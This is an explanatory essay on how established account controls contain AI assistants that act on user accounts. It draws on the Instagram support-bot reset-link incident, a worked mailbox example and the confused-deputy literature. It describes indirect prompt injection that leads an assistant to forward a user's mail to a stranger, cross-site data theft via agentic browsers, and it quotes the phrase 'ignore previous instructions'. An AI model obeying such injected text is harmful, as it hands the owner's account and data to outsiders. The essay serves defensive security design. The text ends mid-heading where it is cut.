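# How established account security controls limit the damage when a platform's AI assistant fails

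## How an AI assistant comes to act on a user's account

Online platforms have begun to let their AI assistants act on a user's account, for example by resetting a password, reading and sending mail, changing a setting or placing an order. These assistants are language-model features that can take actions as well as answer questions. In spring 2026, outsiders asked Instagram's AI support assistant for password-reset links to other people's accounts and received them at their own email addresses. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people as affected. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), the links let the outsiders into accounts protected only by a password, but not into accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof besides the password at login.

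The new feature failed, but the older control behind it still worked. Engineers built that control and three similar ones to stop outsiders and faulty software, years before anyone connected a language model to account settings. How much each control still protects depends on what the assistant can access and how it fails.

### From login to action

People usually log in with a password, which is something they know. A second factor adds something they have, such as a phone app that generates one-time codes. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US standards institute's digital identity guidelines, requires at least 15 characters for a password used alone and eight for one used with a second factor. If a person types a one-time code into a fake login page, whoever runs that page can relay the code to the real one. Hardware keys built on the WebAuthn standard prevent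 this because the secret they use depends on the domain name of the site requesting the login.

Asking users for both proofs at every click would be impractical, so the service opens a session, a period during which it accepts requests without asking again. Under NIST's *Session Management* rules, the service generates a random secret of at least 64 bits at login and shares it with the user's software. A browser normally keeps this secret in a cookie, a short piece of text that it sends back to the site with every request. The service then treats requests carrying the cookie as coming from the user. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011) explains that the cookie often holds only an identifier, which the server uses to look up the rest of the session's data. Barth also warned that encrypting and signing a cookie's contents does not prevent someone from copying the entire cookie and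 replaying it from another browser.

Each later request carries the cookie and names an action. Software that works outside the browser session instead presents a token, a string that lets it act on the account without the password. In both cases, the server must separately decide whether the request may perform that action. This decision is authorization, as opposed to authentication. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) stress in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that knowing which agent sent a request does not establish that the agent may do what it asks on a given person's behalf.

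An assistant adds a loop in front of the request. The platform's software gives the model a list of tools, each a function with named inputs (for "send mail", a recipient and a text). The model writes out a call, the software runs the call with whatever credential it holds, and the result goes back to the model as more text. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one step of the loop as

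$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t)$$

Here $f$ is the language model, $a_t$ the action it produces at step $t$, $p$ the user's prompt, $Tr_{t-1}$ the record of earlier actions and their results, and $M_t$ the assistant's stored memory. An email the assistant opened at step three is part of $Tr$ at step four. The model therefore bases its next action on both the owner's words and a stranger's, and no term in the formula marks which are which. Siu and colleagues treat tracing an action to its source as a separate function, which real systems may only approximate.

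The loop also splits up roles that one person used to fill. Surapani and colleagues point out that the user who makes the request, the model that chooses the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the call may all be separate.

### The four established controls

Two-factor authentication protects an account from someone who has guessed, bought or phished the password. The check happens at login, and the session that follows relies on it. Account recovery, which restores access to someone who cannot log in normally, is another way into the account and has its own checks. NIST forbids services from sending second-factor codes by email but lets them email recovery codes.

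Session binding ties a session or token to one device, key or network, so that a copied cookie or token doesn't work elsewhere. NIST describes one version, device-bound session credentials, as emerging. In this version, the browser proves that it holds a secret without sending it, and may keep the secret in protected storage that is harder for malware to reach.

A rate limit caps how many actions an account, user or program may take in a given time. At login, the cap applies to failed attempts, to guard against guessing. NIST requires a service to disable a password or code generator after at most 100 consecutive wrong attempts. A hundred guesses at a six-digit code have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and NIST chose the limit of 100 to balance that risk against the nuisance of locking out the real owner. It also recommends limiting login prompts sent to a phone, because attackers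 have flooded people with prompts until they approved one to make it stop. Services put similar caps on messages, orders and automated requests to guard against spam or a program stuck in a loop.

Permission scoping limits which data and actions a program or its token can reach. The standard tool for it is OAuth. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems that arose when people gave their passwords to other companies' applications. Each application had to store the password, typically in clear text, and gained far more access than it needed. The owner could not cut off one application without changing the password for all of them, and a break-in at any one exposed everything the password protected. In Hardt's example of the alternative, a printing service receives a token for a customer's stored photos and never learns the customer's password.

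### Three ways to give an assistant authority

A support assistant has to help people who cannot log in, so it cannot act through their logged-in sessions. It uses the platform's own authority, which extends to every account, an arrangement called *platform authority* here. Meta (2026) launched its support assistant on Facebook and Instagram in March. The actions it listed for the assistant included password resets, privacy settings and profile changes, available immediately on Facebook and later on Instagram. Meta had also begun to offer the assistant to people who could not get into their accounts. Its *Customer support* page adds help with setting up two-factor authentication. Keeping such an assistant to the right account depends entirely on whatever check the platform's engineers put between the conversation and a password reset.

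AI browsers use the *in-session* arrangement. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an agent that views pages, clicks and types inside the user's own browser. Its requests come from the user's device and carry the user's cookies, so a website has little to distinguish them from requests the user makes. OpenAI also built a logged-out mode, which gives the agent no access to the user's credentials. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced in October 2025, OpenAI's security chief recommended this mode for any task that does not need the user's accounts, and considered the logged-in mode most appropriate for well-defined actions on very trusted sites.

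In the *delegated-token* arrangement the assistant holds an OAuth token for some other service, say a calendar or a shop. The usual sequence runs as follows:

1. The assistant sends the owner to the authorization server, the system that issues tokens for that service.
2. The owner logs in there, so the assistant never handles the password, and approves a stated scope.
3. The authorization server returns a one-time code, which the assistant exchanges for an access token with a set scope and lifetime.
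4. The assistant presents the token with each request, and the service checks that it is valid.

An access token often comes with a refresh token, which the assistant can use to get a new access token when the old one expires, without involving the owner. NIST cautions that both tokens may stay valid long after the owner has left, and it bars services from treating a token alone as a sign that the owner is present. An assistant that runs errands overnight normally acts while the owner is away.

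### An invented account

One product can mix these arrangements. In an invented example, Ines has a mailbox and a login at an online shop. She opens the mailbox with a password and a six-digit code from an app on her phone, and the mail provider binds her session to her laptop. The shop has her card on file. It also asks for a password and a code, but it emails the code to her mailbox, which NIST's rules would not allow. It sends password-reset links there too. The provider caps outgoing mail at 200 messages a day, and the shop caps orders at ten. The provider's assistant has five tools.

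| Tool | What it does | Authority it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Searches and opens any message | Ines's mailbox session |
| Send mail | Writes to any address | Ines's mailbox session |
| Change settings | Edits forwarding rules, the recovery address and the second factor | Ines's mailbox session |
| Place order | Buys from the shop with the saved card | A token from the shop, limited to orders |
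| Recover account | Resets the mailbox password for someone who cannot log in | The mail provider's own authority |

Ines asks the assistant to reorder the printer paper she bought last time. It reads her mail, finds the receipt and places the order.

### Four ways the feature fails

Suppose one of the messages the assistant opens along the way comes from a stranger and tells it to forward all mail from the shop to an outside address. This is a prompt injection, which is text placed where an assistant will read it and written so that the assistant treats it as an instruction. The injection succeeds if the model writes the call to forward the mail. Siu and colleagues call this case indirect injection because the instruction comes from a source with no authority over the task and reaches the assistant through material it reads. In direct injection, an authorized user types text into the conversation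 that goes against higher-ranking instructions, such as the operator's. Both definitions depend on who gave the instruction and what the task was, because an instruction in an email is sometimes legitimate. For example, Ines may have mailed herself a to-do list.

A successful injection against an in-session assistant can affect sites other than the one it came from. Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which stops the code on one website from reading another's data, but an agent that reads every open page can carry data from one site to another. In tests in January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) demonstrated this kind of data theft on ChatGPT Atlas and found the preconditions for it in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a summary of the work, concludes that in several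 of these browsers the barrier between sites is now only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection.

Other failures come from the ordinary code behind the assistant. Ines's provider must confirm that the person asking to recover her account is Ines. If a programmer leaves that check out, the model can behave as intended and still give someone else access to her mailbox. Meta explained the Instagram incident this way, though the attackers' video, which Krebs on Security (2026) described, shows them simply telling the bot to link a new address.

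A thief may also bypass the model by copying the shop's token from the provider's servers. The thief can then place orders directly, within the token's scope and the shop's cap, until the token expires or somebody revokes it. Nothing in the assistant's conversation would look odd. A provider that runs such an assistant for a million customers keeps a million of these tokens, which makes its storage a better target than any one customer's laptop.

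An assistant can also make mistakes without an attacker, such as ordering ten boxes of paper when Ines wanted one. There is little public evidence about such mistakes. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, relays a March 2026 report that an in-house AI agent at Meta had exposed sensitive user data to unauthorized people, but gives no cause.

### Three views and five questions

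Engineers and researchers disagree about where the main defence against these failures should sit. Some favour containment, which assumes that the model will sometimes fail and relies on controls outside it that apply the same rules whatever text the model reads. Others argue that the established controls check the wrong thing. These controls verify that a request comes from the right account, device or program, and a misled assistant passes all of those checks. It acts as a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone else induces to misuse that authority. A third group focuses on training and testing the model to make it harder to mislead.

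Which of them is right, and for which arrangement, comes down to five questions that evidence can at least partly answer:

- Can the assistant reset or read the second factor?
- Does binding a session to a device still help when the assistant works inside that session?
- How much harm fits under a rate limit?
- Are the permission limits on assistants and their tokens narrow enough?
- Can a confirmation prompt put the user back in charge?

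## The case for containing the assistant with controls outside it

Engineers who favour containment start by asking what the surrounding software would do with the worst call that the model's tools allow. If that call can do little harm, it matters less how often or why the model goes wrong.

Security designers expected parts of a system to fail long before language models existed. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder noted that test attacks on many general-purpose computer systems had all succeeded, and that even systems built with security as an important goal had flaws. Because nobody knew a complete method for keeping flaws out of a large system, they collected eight design principles that tend to make flaws rarer and less serious. They treated a violation of any principle as a warning to examine that part of the design more closely.

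Engineers can't reliably predict where a language model will fail. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe models that fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks and react to small changes in wording. They consider these weaknesses scientifically difficult to characterise. They also caution that some techniques for overseeing agents depend on properties of current models that may not last. A limit written in ordinary code doesn't depend on those properties.

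### Four principles, applied to one mailbox

*Least privilege* means that every program and every user has only the privileges the job requires. When Ines asks for more printer paper, the assistant needs only to find one receipt and place one order, but it holds all five of the provider's tools, including the one that edits her forwarding rules. If the provider's software offered the model only a search of the shop's receipts and the order tool for this job, a stranger's instruction to forward Ines's mail might still mislead the model, but the model would have no tool for forwarding. At worst, it could place some bad orders at one shop, within the shop's cap.

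An assistant's tools can give it more access than their names suggest. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of a user, O'Hara, who lacks access to file X but may be able to change the list of people who have it, or change who may edit that list. The "change settings" tool creates the same problem in Ines's mailbox. An assistant that cannot read mail could still add a rule that copies every message to an outside address, and one that can edit the recovery address can give someone else control of the account. A tool that edits security settings therefore effectively gives the assistant account-level privileges, which let it do most of what the owner could do.

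*Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that engineers should be sceptical of any shortcut that saves time by remembering an earlier check. Ines's provider takes such a shortcut when it accepts a new forwarding rule in the afternoon because she logged in that morning. Under complete mediation, it would check the rule when the request arrives, including the address and the mail it covers (now called per-call authorization). Identifying the source is harder, because nothing in the model's call shows whether Ines or a stranger prompted it.

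The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six security agencies in five countries, describes a scenario that shows the danger of relying on stored authorization decisions. A company gives its customer-support agent broad access at start-up and adds a scheduling component from another firm. An attacker takes over the component and, because the agent relies on stored decisions, can use account-management functions that should have required a new check each time. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

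*Separation of privilege* means that an action requires two keys, which different people or programs can hold. Banks use the principle for safe-deposit boxes. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that once the keys are separated, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to defeat the lock. If the provider required a fresh code from Ines's phone before changing the recovery address, a stranger who had completely deceived the assistant would still lack the code. This protection is lost when one party can get both keys, as at Ines's shop, where reset links and codes both arrive in the mailbox that the assistant reads.

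*Fail-safe defaults* means the system refuses a request unless some rule permits it. This makes engineers' mistakes easier to notice. When they leave an entry off a list of permitted things, the system refuses something legitimate and a user soon complains, whereas an omission from a list of forbidden things allows something harmful and perhaps nobody notices. If Ines's provider blocks forwarding to addresses it has linked to thieves, the stranger only has to register a new one. If the provider instead permits forwarding only to addresses Ines has confirmed, the stranger's rule fails, and a typical mistake means Ines has to confirm her accountant's address a second time.

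### A small monitor in front of a large program

Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted protection code to be small enough for people to inspect line by line, because ordinary use rarely touches improper access paths and errors there can stay hidden for years. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) showed how to extract a small protective core from a large existing program, OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote computers. For each connection, the OpenSSH server ran a process with superuser privileges, which give full control of the machine. The process needed these privileges for only a few operations, such as checking a password or signing with the server's private key. But it also decoded everything that arrived over the network, so a decoding error could give a stranger full control of the machine.

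Provos and colleagues split the process in two, a design they call privilege separation. It works as follows:

1. When a connection arrives, the server starts a privileged process, the monitor, which in turn starts a second process.
2. The second process gives up its privileges. It takes on an otherwise unused user identity, and the only part of the file system it can see is an empty directory where it cannot create files. It then handles all the network traffic.
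3. When it needs a privileged operation, it sends the monitor a request of a numbered type.
4. The monitor looks up that type in a table of the requests it accepts at the current stage of the login. At the start it accepts two. An invalid request makes the monitor terminate.
5. For a valid request, the monitor performs the operation and returns the result. It sends back a signature but never the private key, and it compares the password itself and reports only success or failure.
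6. After a successful login, the monitor starts a new process that has the privileges of the user who logged in and no others.

The two processes together run about 26,000 lines of code, including outside libraries. After the split, 67.7% of those lines ran without special privileges. On the rough assumption that errors are spread evenly through the code, the researchers estimated that two-thirds of future errors would give an attacker no extra privileges. The monitor took up 900 lines. The split required changing about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 existing lines and writing about 3,000 new ones. Logging in with compression took 0.777 seconds after the split, up from 0.775.

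They also examined known flaws in OpenSSH, each of which could have given an attacker superuser privileges. One was an arithmetic error in the code that processed network packets. Another was in an outside compression library, where no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found it. By their analysis, splitting OpenSSH into a privileged monitor and an unprivileged process would have contained all of these flaws, including some that nobody knew about when they built the monitor. For language models, protection against unknown flaws is the most important property, because no developer can list in advance the messages that will mislead a model. The result assumes that the operating system is sound and that programmers audit the monitor's interface carefully, because an attacker who controls the unprivileged process will attack the monitor next.

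In an assistant, the model corresponds to the unprivileged process, since it processes whatever outsiders write, and the software that runs the tools corresponds to the monitor. In account recovery, the software would generate a recovery code, send it to the address already on file and check the reply against the code, as the OpenSSH monitor checks a password. The model could pass messages back and forth but could not declare anyone verified. According to Meta, the code behind Instagram's assistant lacked such a check.

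The parallel is weaker for everyday tasks. The login protocol fixes the order of events, so a short table can list every valid request at each stage. But Ines can ask for anything in any order, so a table that covered her requests would have to permit far more.

### Why the barriers must fail separately

The argument for containment depends on one condition: the control must not share a cause of failure with the assistant. Some simple probabilities show how much hangs on it. Take a malicious message at random. Let $A$ be the event that it misleads the assistant into writing a harmful call, and $B$ the event that the outside control would fail on it. Harm requires both:

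$$P(A \cap B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$$

If the two failures are independent, then $P(B \mid A)$ is simply $P(B)$ and the two rates multiply. Suppose the assistant fails on 5% of malicious messages and the control on 2%. Both fail on 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or one message in a thousand. If the failures tend to coincide, the general formula, with $p = P(A)$, $q = P(B)$ and $\rho$ for the correlation between them, is

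$$P(A \cap B) = pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

| How the failures relate | Probability that both fail | Harmful messages per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent ($\rho = 0$) | 0.001 | 1 |
| Mildly correlated ($\rho = 0.2$) | 0.007 | 7 |
| Every message that defeats the control also misleads the assistant ($\rho \approx 0.62$) | 0.020 | 20 |

The assistant fails on 5% of messages and the control on 2% in every row. Testing each one separately would therefore not reveal the twentyfold difference in harm across the rows.

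Designers can easily build in shared causes of failure by accident. A second language model that reads the same email as the first may be fooled by the same wording. A control that accepts the assistant's report that a user has proved their identity fails whenever the assistant does, and so does a spending limit that the assistant can raise. In their guidance, the six agencies recommend constraints that agents cannot override, logs that agents cannot write to, and a ban on agents changing their own privileges, all of which remove a shared cause. Their recommendation that a second agent check new tasks against policy before the first one runs them is more doubtful. If both agents run on the same model and read the same email, the check could sit near the bottom row of the table. A checker that saw only the proposed call, not the email, would share less with the assistant.

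Repeated attempts erode the protection that a model's low error rate provides. If each message has an independent 5% chance of misleading the assistant, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. Adding a fixed rule in code limits this risk because sending more messages can't create a hole in the rule. If engineers put the chance that the rule already has a hole at 2%, the attacker's overall chance of success levels off at about 2%. If a second model replaced the rule and had a 2% chance of error on each message, independent of other messages and of the first model, the attacker's chance would be about 10% after a hundred messages and 63% after a thousand.

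Independence alone does not make a control useful, however. Ines's session is bound to her laptop whatever the model reads, but the assistant acts inside that session, so the binding lets all its harmful calls through, and $q$ equals 1 in the formula. Similarly, the shop's cap of ten orders a day does not stop the first ten.

### What security agencies advise

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre stated this view plainly in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text that an outsider types into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart whatever the outsider types. David C argues that a language model has no such separation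 to enforce, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem.

Designers should therefore plan for the harm an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can call. They should rely more on "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards" that limit the system's actions than on keeping malicious text away from the model. David C is particularly wary of filters for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Saltzer and Schroeder raised the same objection to lists of forbidden things.

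David C also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. Under this rule, once Ines's assistant had opened the stranger's email, it could do only what the stranger could, such as send Ines another email. Followed strictly, the rule would also block the printer paper order, because the receipt comes from outside too. The provider could get round this by having one process with no tools read the receipt and return an item number, and another, which never saw the mail, place the order. The six agencies similarly recommend separate agents for separate functions, with strict controls on what passes between them.

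The agencies' guidance, announced by the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) on May 1, has the same starting point. The agencies write that, until practices mature, organisations "should assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly" and should put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They want a central system to verify identity and authorization for each request. They also want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added that measures specific to AI should complement, not replace, established security practices.

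NIST has not gone as far. In January, NIST (2026) asked the public for comments on the security of AI agents, noting that its own researchers had demonstrated the risk of attackers hijacking them. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found that commenters widely agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting. According to the Technology Policy Institute's summary of the comments, *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike all asked for at least one deterministic layer of enforcement outside the model. These are the commenters' opinions, and Elastic and CrowdStrike sell security software. NIST also plans to adapt its standard catalogue of security controls to AI, in a project now named Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, but says the adapted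 controls are still to come.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes rankings of software risks, puts prompt injection first among the risks to language-model applications. Its 2026 list for agents includes goal hijacking, tool misuse and identity abuse, according to *Agentic AI security explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI. These lists show which risks developers should worry about, but not whether the main defence belongs inside the model or outside it.

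### The authority that remains

The main objection to containment is that a useful assistant must hold real authority, and anyone who misleads the assistant can use that authority. Provos and colleagues conceded that, for software in general, an attacker can still gain the privileges an application needs to operate, even under least privilege.

In OpenSSH's design, the unprivileged process needs almost no authority before login, so an attacker who captures it gains almost nothing. After login, the process has all the user's privileges. Two of the reviewed flaws arose at that stage, and the separation limited the attacker to what the logged-in user could already do. This was a success for OpenSSH because the attacker was the logged-in user. With a mailbox assistant, the attacker is a stranger who wants the user's privileges.

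Containment is therefore strongest for a support assistant that helps people who are locked out. It needs no power over any account until software outside the model has verified the person, so it resembles the process before login, while an assistant inside Ines's session resembles the process after login.

BSA, a software trade group, told NIST that static policies are difficult to enforce because of how agents switch between tools, and that rule-based controls are difficult to apply because agents behave unpredictably, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Surapani and colleagues lean more towards containment and do not treat the planning model as an inherently trusted decision-maker. But they name two main gaps in existing designs: enforcing rules at the moment of each call, and limiting what many individually permitted calls can add up to.

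Defenders of containment can reply that an assistant's permissions can be granted separately, and that the most dangerous ones are often those it needs least. Ines changes her recovery address perhaps once in several years, so entering a code from her phone each time is little trouble and keeps a stranger from taking over the account. She places orders more often, but the shop caps them and she can cancel or return most of them. The unpredictability that worries BSA matters less for rules like these, because the provider can refuse every change of recovery address that arrives without a code, even if it can't predict what the model will do.

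Reading and sending mail are harder to defend this way, because they are what the assistant is for and nobody can recall a leaked message. David C argues that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. The six agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. That advice is consistent, but it rules out the mail-reading assistants that platforms already offer, since a mailbox full of receipts and reset links is sensitive. A provider that keeps both tools in one assistant can cap the number of messages and restrict the recipients. Within those limits, the call that sends an invoice to Ines's accountant reaches the mail server in the same form whether Ines or a stranger asked for it.

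## The case that these controls check the wrong thing

Suppose the stranger's email gets Ines's assistant to ask the mail provider to forward her mail to an outside address. Ines logged in that morning with her password and a code, and the request arrives in that session, from the laptop the session is bound to. It is the only settings change that day, so it doesn't exceed a rate limit, and the assistant has permission to change forwarding rules. The provider therefore forwards Ines's mail to the stranger, even though every control worked as intended.

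Critics of the established controls argue that tightening them would not have helped. A longer code or a stronger device key gives the provider better evidence of who is connected, but the provider already knew that and lacked evidence of whose wishes the request carried out. In the 1970s, a computing company lost its billing records because of the same gap when a compiler was misled.

### A compiler and a billing file

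*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) contains what Hardy called a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its Fortran compiler in a directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Engineers had also made the compiler record which language features people used, in the file (SYSX)STAT. To let it write there, they gave it a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in SYSX.

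Tymshare's billing records, (SYSX)BILL, were in the same directory. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file for writing because the compiler had the necessary permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy went through the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but that directory did not exist under that name when programmers wrote the code, and someone with legitimate access might want output there. It could refuse (SYSX)BILL, but the directory held other sensitive files, and programmers would have to edit the compiler whenever somebody added one. The code was correct when programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler a new permission.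 To notice this, an engineer would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

An access list, which records who may do what to each file, would not have solved the problem either. Hardy left the proof as an exercise. Suppose Tymshare had listed the compiler as a permitted writer of the statistics file only. That would have saved the billing records, but a user could still have destroyed the statistics by naming (SYSX)STAT as the debugging file. The compiler needs permission to write to (SYSX)STAT so that it can store its statistics, and it still has that permission when a user tricks it into writing something else there. Requiring the user to have permission as well would block the trick, but it would also stop the compiler from recording statistics for ordinary users.

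According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, and no way to tell the operating system which one to use. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between the two. But some programs needed more than two hats, and other kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. The rules for opening a file grew so complicated that the last version Hardy wrote down had fourteen "ands" and "ors".

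*ACLs Don't* (2009), by Tyler Close, generalises the point. Its abstract states that access lists cannot make correct decisions when more than two parties are involved, because information needed for the decision is lost when one program passes a message to another. An assistant that reads its owner's mail always involves at least three parties: the owner, the assistant and whoever wrote the mail.

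### Joining the name to the right

The compiler's licence is an example of ambient authority. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines this as authority that a program exercises without selecting it, and compares it to a door that opens without a key for anyone entitled to enter. On an ordinary Unix system, a program opens a file by giving its name, without presenting a credential for it, and the system checks whether the program may have it. A browser cookie works similarly, since the browser attaches it to every request to a site, whatever prompted the request.

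A capability is an unforgeable reference that names one object and carries the right to use it. Under Hardy's remedy, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and each user would give it another for the debugging file. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability to give, so typing the file's name would do nothing, and the compiler would not need to check names or permissions. Hardy reported that systems built this way were usually smaller than comparable ones with access lists, because capabilities replaced many separate mechanisms. He was a senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind one such system, KeyKOS.

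Holders also need a way to pass on part of a right. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token, called a macaroon, that any holder can narrow before handing it on. The holder adds conditions, called caveats, without contacting the service that issued the token. Suppose Ines's shop gives the mail provider a macaroon for placing orders on her account. When she asks for printer paper, the provider's software adds the caveats "item is printer paper", "quantity is one" and "before 3 p.m. today", and gives the assistant only the narrowed copy.

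A chain of digests prevents the assistant from removing the caveats:

$$s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, n), \qquad s_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i)$$

Here $K$ is a secret key that only the shop knows, $n$ identifies the macaroon and $c_i$ is the $i$-th caveat. HMAC is a standard function that combines a key and a message into a short digest. Nobody can compute the digest without the key or work back from the digest to the key. The macaroon contains $n$, the caveats and only the last digest. To add a caveat, the provider uses the current digest as the key for computing the next digest. To remove a caveat, the assistant would need an earlier digest, which its copy does not contain. The shop can use $K$ to recompute the whole chain, compare the result with the last digest and check every caveat against the order.

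Caveats can also require proof from another service, such as proof that Ines has just confirmed the order on her phone. Macaroons are still bearer credentials, like cookies, so a thief who copies one can use it, but only within its caveats.

### Two problems under one name

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gives a formal definition. Write $(o, r)$ for the right to perform operation $o$ on resource $r$, and $\mathrm{Priv}(X)$ for the set of rights that $X$ holds. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user $U$ and a deputy $D$ such that:

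1. $(o, r) \notin \mathrm{Priv}(U)$: the user lacks the right.
2. $(o, r) \in \mathrm{Priv}(D)$: the deputy has it.
3. $U$ sends a request to $D$.
4. As a consequence of that request, $D$ performs $o$ on $r$.

Taken literally, the definition also covers some innocent cases. A customer cannot move money between banks, but a payment service can, and does so at the customer's request. Gallo therefore refines the first condition so that it depends on whether the user had the right to *cause* the action. The customer making the payment has that right.

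People now use "confused deputy" for two kinds of incident with assistants. On Instagram, the assistant used the platform's authority for a stranger, which fits the definition directly. In Ines's mailbox, the assistant uses Ines's own authority for a third party, and whether that fits depends on who counts as $U$.

| Condition | Instagram, $U$ = the stranger in the chat | Mailbox, $U$ = Ines | Mailbox, $U$ = the email's author |
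|---|---|---|---|
| $U$ lacks the right | Yes | No, she may forward her own mail | Yes |
| The assistant has it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $U$ sends a request | Yes | Yes, for printer paper | Only if an email that the assistant opens is a request |
| The request causes the action | Yes | Only by leading the assistant to the email | Yes |

The two incidents need different fixes. Instagram could have stopped the stranger by verifying that the person in the chat controlled the account. The same check would not protect Ines, because she does control her mailbox. Her provider would have to find out whose words led to the call.

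Specialists in capabilities disagree about whether the mailbox case is a confused deputy. In *Is this a confused deputy?*, Karp (2025) put a similar puzzle to a mailing list. Alice keeps a set of files, and Bob runs a service that tells her which to update. If Bob is malicious, he names the wrong file, and Alice overwrites it using her own permissions. Karp considered this a confused deputy because one party names a file and another writes to it, and Mike Stay came to agree. Raoul Duke replied that Alice cannot be a deputy when she acts for herself. Matt Rice called the puzzle the mirror image of Hardy's case, and Gernot Heiser described Bob as a malicious trustee.

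Duke's objection is weaker for an assistant, because the assistant is a program, separate from Ines, that holds her authority and acts on names other people supply. In *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026), a later thread on the same list, Karp gave a definition that covers both incidents: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else."

Siu and colleagues don't need to settle who the requester is. Ines has every right to forward her mail, but they still count the stranger's email as an injection because the stranger has no authority over the task and forwarding the mail does not serve that task.

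Gallo deals with the mailbox case by narrowing the authority that a request carries. Each request Ines makes selects some of her rights, and every later step must stay within that selection. If she asks for a summary of a document, the selection contains only the right to summarise it. An instruction inside the document to delete her files then fails, even though she could delete them herself. This describes well what Ines would want. But someone has to work out which rights a request like "reorder the printer paper" selects, and Gallo leaves the problem of proving what caused each step to later work.

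Gallo also proves a general version of Hardy's exercise. If an authorization decision depends only on the operation and the resource, two requests that differ only in their cause must get the same answer. Binding a token to a device key doesn't change this, because it shows only that the rightful holder presented the token, and the holder may be using it for somebody else's purpose. According to the paper, a system has to give up one of three things: decisions that ignore cause, programs that hold authority of their own alongside a requester's, or safety from confused deputies. Gallo would give up the first.

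### The browser as a deputy

Web developers have already had to fix a version of the mailbox problem, known as cross-site request forgery. If Ines's provider relied on her cookie alone, the attack would run as follows:

1. Ines logs in to her mailbox, and her browser stores the session cookie.
2. In another tab, she opens a page that the stranger controls. It contains a form addressed to the provider's forwarding settings, with the stranger's address already filled in.
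3. A script on the page submits the form. The browser attaches Ines's cookie, as it does to any request to the provider.
4. The provider receives a valid cookie from Ines's own browser and adds the rule.

Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!*, an essay from a web-server project, compares the browser to Hardy's compiler. The browser works for its user, but it also follows the instructions of the sites it displays, and its requests don't show whether the user or a site prompted them.

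The most popular fix puts an unguessable secret into the form on the provider's settings page, and the provider rejects any submission without it. The stranger's page cannot supply the secret because the browser's same-origin policy prevents its scripts from reading the provider's pages. Waterken describes this as a move from ambient to explicit authority, since the request itself must now include proof that it is authorised. This is the best evidence for the critics' view, because the fix worked by changing what the server checked, without stronger logins or browsers that could recognise malicious forms.

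But the secret proves only that the request came from the genuine form. Waterken's essay is about clickjacking, an attack that can get past this proof. The attacker loads the genuine page invisibly on top of a game, so a player who clicks on the game presses a button on the hidden page. The site accepts the request because the form contains its secret. Waterken proposes putting an unguessable secret in the page's address too, which would prevent the attacker from loading the page.

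An assistant working inside Ines's session is in much the same position as the player. It opens the provider's real settings page, which contains the real secret, and types in the stranger's address. The stranger never needs to learn the secret or the page's URL, because the assistant can reach the page from Ines's mailbox. The precedent therefore supports the critics' diagnosis, but developers can't simply reuse the fix. The fix worked because the attacker couldn't read or operate the victim's pages, and the assistant can do both.

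### When one program reads every site

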